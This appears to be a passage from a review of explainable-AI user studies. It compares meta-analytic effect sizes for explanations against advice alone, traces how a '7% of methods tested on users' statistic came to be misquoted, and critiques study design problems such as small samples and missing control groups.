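Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, combined nine articles on classification tasks, in which people choose among fixed answers. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 27. Both kept the effect of the explanation separate from the effect of the advice:

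| Comparison | Schemmer and colleagues | Haag |
|---|---|---|
| Explained advice against no AI | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
| Explained advice against advice alone | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. Nearly all of the benefit comes from the advice. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 is a gain of about 1.4 points. A random person with explanations would outscore a random person with advice alone about 53% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

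The two analyses include many of the same studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. They also define explanations differently. Schemmer and colleagues counted a simple confidence score as an explanation, while Haag counted it as part of the advice.

Even the small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from unclear random assignment or excluding many participants. The average effect of adding explanations was 0.28 in high-risk studies and 0.05 in low-risk studies, where it was not significant. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect falls to 0.07 and is no longer significant (p = 0.06).

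A small average could hide large benefits in some experiments and harm in others. Schemmer and colleagues estimated that the true effect in a new study could lie anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74. Effects seem to vary less in Haag's larger set of studies, where removing five unusual comparisons out of 68 left the average at 0.10 and removed most of the variation beyond what chance would produce.

Schemmer and colleagues compared types of data but not types of explanation. They found that people with AI help did better on text than on tables. Haag did compare types of explanation, again with advice alone as the baseline:

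| Type of explanation | Effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.19) |
| Similar examples | 0.07 (−0.14 to 0.27) |
| Counterfactual | −0.02 (−0.26 to 0.21) |

Only attribution had a significant effect, but the three types did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.49). Given the intervals, the gap between attribution and counterfactuals could be anywhere from about 0.4 in favour of attribution to about 0.1 in favour of counterfactuals. Most of the evidence for that gap comes from comparing separate studies with different tasks, which is less reliable than comparing the two types within one study.

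Haag's categories do not separate socially inspired designs from attribution outputs either. The attribution category includes "why not" explanations, which are contrastive. The counterfactual category includes anchor rules, which give conditions under which the prediction would stay the same rather than change. Haag reports no separate estimates for contrastive, selective or goal-based explanations, or for conversation.

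The selection rules also exclude several of the tests on which new designs have done well. Haag left out studies in which people predicted a model's output, and those in which people saw explanations only after a task, to help with the next one. This made the remaining results easier to compare, but it excluded prediction tasks, on which people in the study by Mindlin and colleagues did better when they could choose their questions.

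Haag interprets the results to mean that the type of explanation is too broad a category. According to cognitive fit theory, people do better when information comes in a form that suits the task, so the same type of explanation can help in one task and hinder in another. The success of altered X-rays and the poor results of counterfactual tables fit this theory, but the meta-analysis did not measure how well each explanation suited its task, so it does not test the theory.

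### Where the 7% comes from

Developers have published many more explanation methods than researchers have tested on people. Papers on counterfactuals often support this point with a figure of 7%, but they disagree about what it counts. The source is a survey of 100 counterfactual methods by Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*. It contains three different counts:

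| What the paper did | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ran any user study | 36 of 117 papers | 31% |
| Ran a user study of its own method | 25 of 100 method papers | 25% |
| Compared its method with another in a user study | 7 of 100 method papers | 7% |

The abstract gives the share of methods tested on users as 21%, not 25%. The 25 studies were probably divided by all 117 papers rather than by the 100 that proposed a method.

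The 7% figure was first misreported in a paper by some of the same researchers. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) correctly describes it in one section as the share of papers that test competing methods against each other, but the abstract gives it as the share of methods tested on users. Röber and colleagues then cited that paper for the claim that only 7% of papers proposing such methods include "any type of user evaluation". The correct figure for that claim is at least 25%.

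The original 7% figure is still a serious criticism, because users cannot choose between methods that nobody has compared. But it describes the literature up to 2021, and the share may have changed since.

Without user tests, developers often rely on calculations, such as how close a counterfactual is to the original case. Keane and colleagues object that nobody had shown that people find closer counterfactuals more plausible. They cite studies by Förster and colleagues in which people rated explanations with two or three changes well above those with one.

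Delaney and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they asked people to explain why a program had misread handwritten digits and simple drawings. Many programs explain such a mistake by making the smallest change to the picture that would fix it. People made larger changes that brought the picture closer to a typical example of the correct class. This does not show which kind of counterfactual would teach people most about the program.

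### Weaknesses that recur

Small samples are the most common problem. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.09, an experiment would need about 1,900 people in each group. It would still need about 130 per group to detect an effect of 0.35, the advantage of predicted foils over unilateral explanations in the exercise experiment. The loan experiment that compared counterfactuals with SHAP had 48 people per group, and the study of two-sided ChatGPT arguments had 16.

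Besides missing real differences, small studies tend to exaggerate the ones they find. With 20 people per group, the measured difference between two designs must exceed 0.6 standard deviations to be statistically significant, so a study this small can detect a modest benefit only when chance makes it look large.

Most participants were also recruited online and had no stake in the decision and little knowledge of the subject. They might ignore an explanation that a professional would study, or accept one that a professional would reject. AIhub, a website about AI research, describes a test with professional fraud analysts in which none of three explanation methods (LIME, SHAP and Tree Interpreter) improved decisions. The analysts had to take time from their regular work to participate, which helps explain why such tests are rare.

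Many researchers simulate the AI, as in the experiments on meals, exercise and mazes. This lets them control when it makes mistakes, but the error rate they choose can determine which design performs best, as it could in the tests of evaluative AI. Explanations written by hand also lack the faults that a real explanation method would introduce.

Measuring many outcomes makes it easy to find a positive result by chance. If a design has no effect and a study tests ten unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one is significant at the 0.05 level is about 40%. Related outcomes, such as trust and perceived usefulness, lower that chance but do not remove it. Excluding many participants adds to the problem, because researchers can choose among several reasonable exclusion rules after seeing the data. Haag treated excluding more than 10% of participants as a possible source of bias. The exercise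 experiment, the maze experiment with Alice and Bob, and the comparison of dialogue with a written report all excluded well over 10%.

Many studies also lack the control groups needed to interpret their results. Haag assessed 444 articles and excluded 101 because they did not measure how well people performed the task. Of the 235 that did and were otherwise relevant, 82 had no suitable control group that worked either unaided or with AI advice alone.

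Studies also often lack a group that sees an attribution output. According to Keane and colleagues, many user studies compare counterfactuals only with no explanation. Adding a group that sees SHAP scores would be cheap in most of these experiments, since the software is free and the participants, task and test would stay the same.
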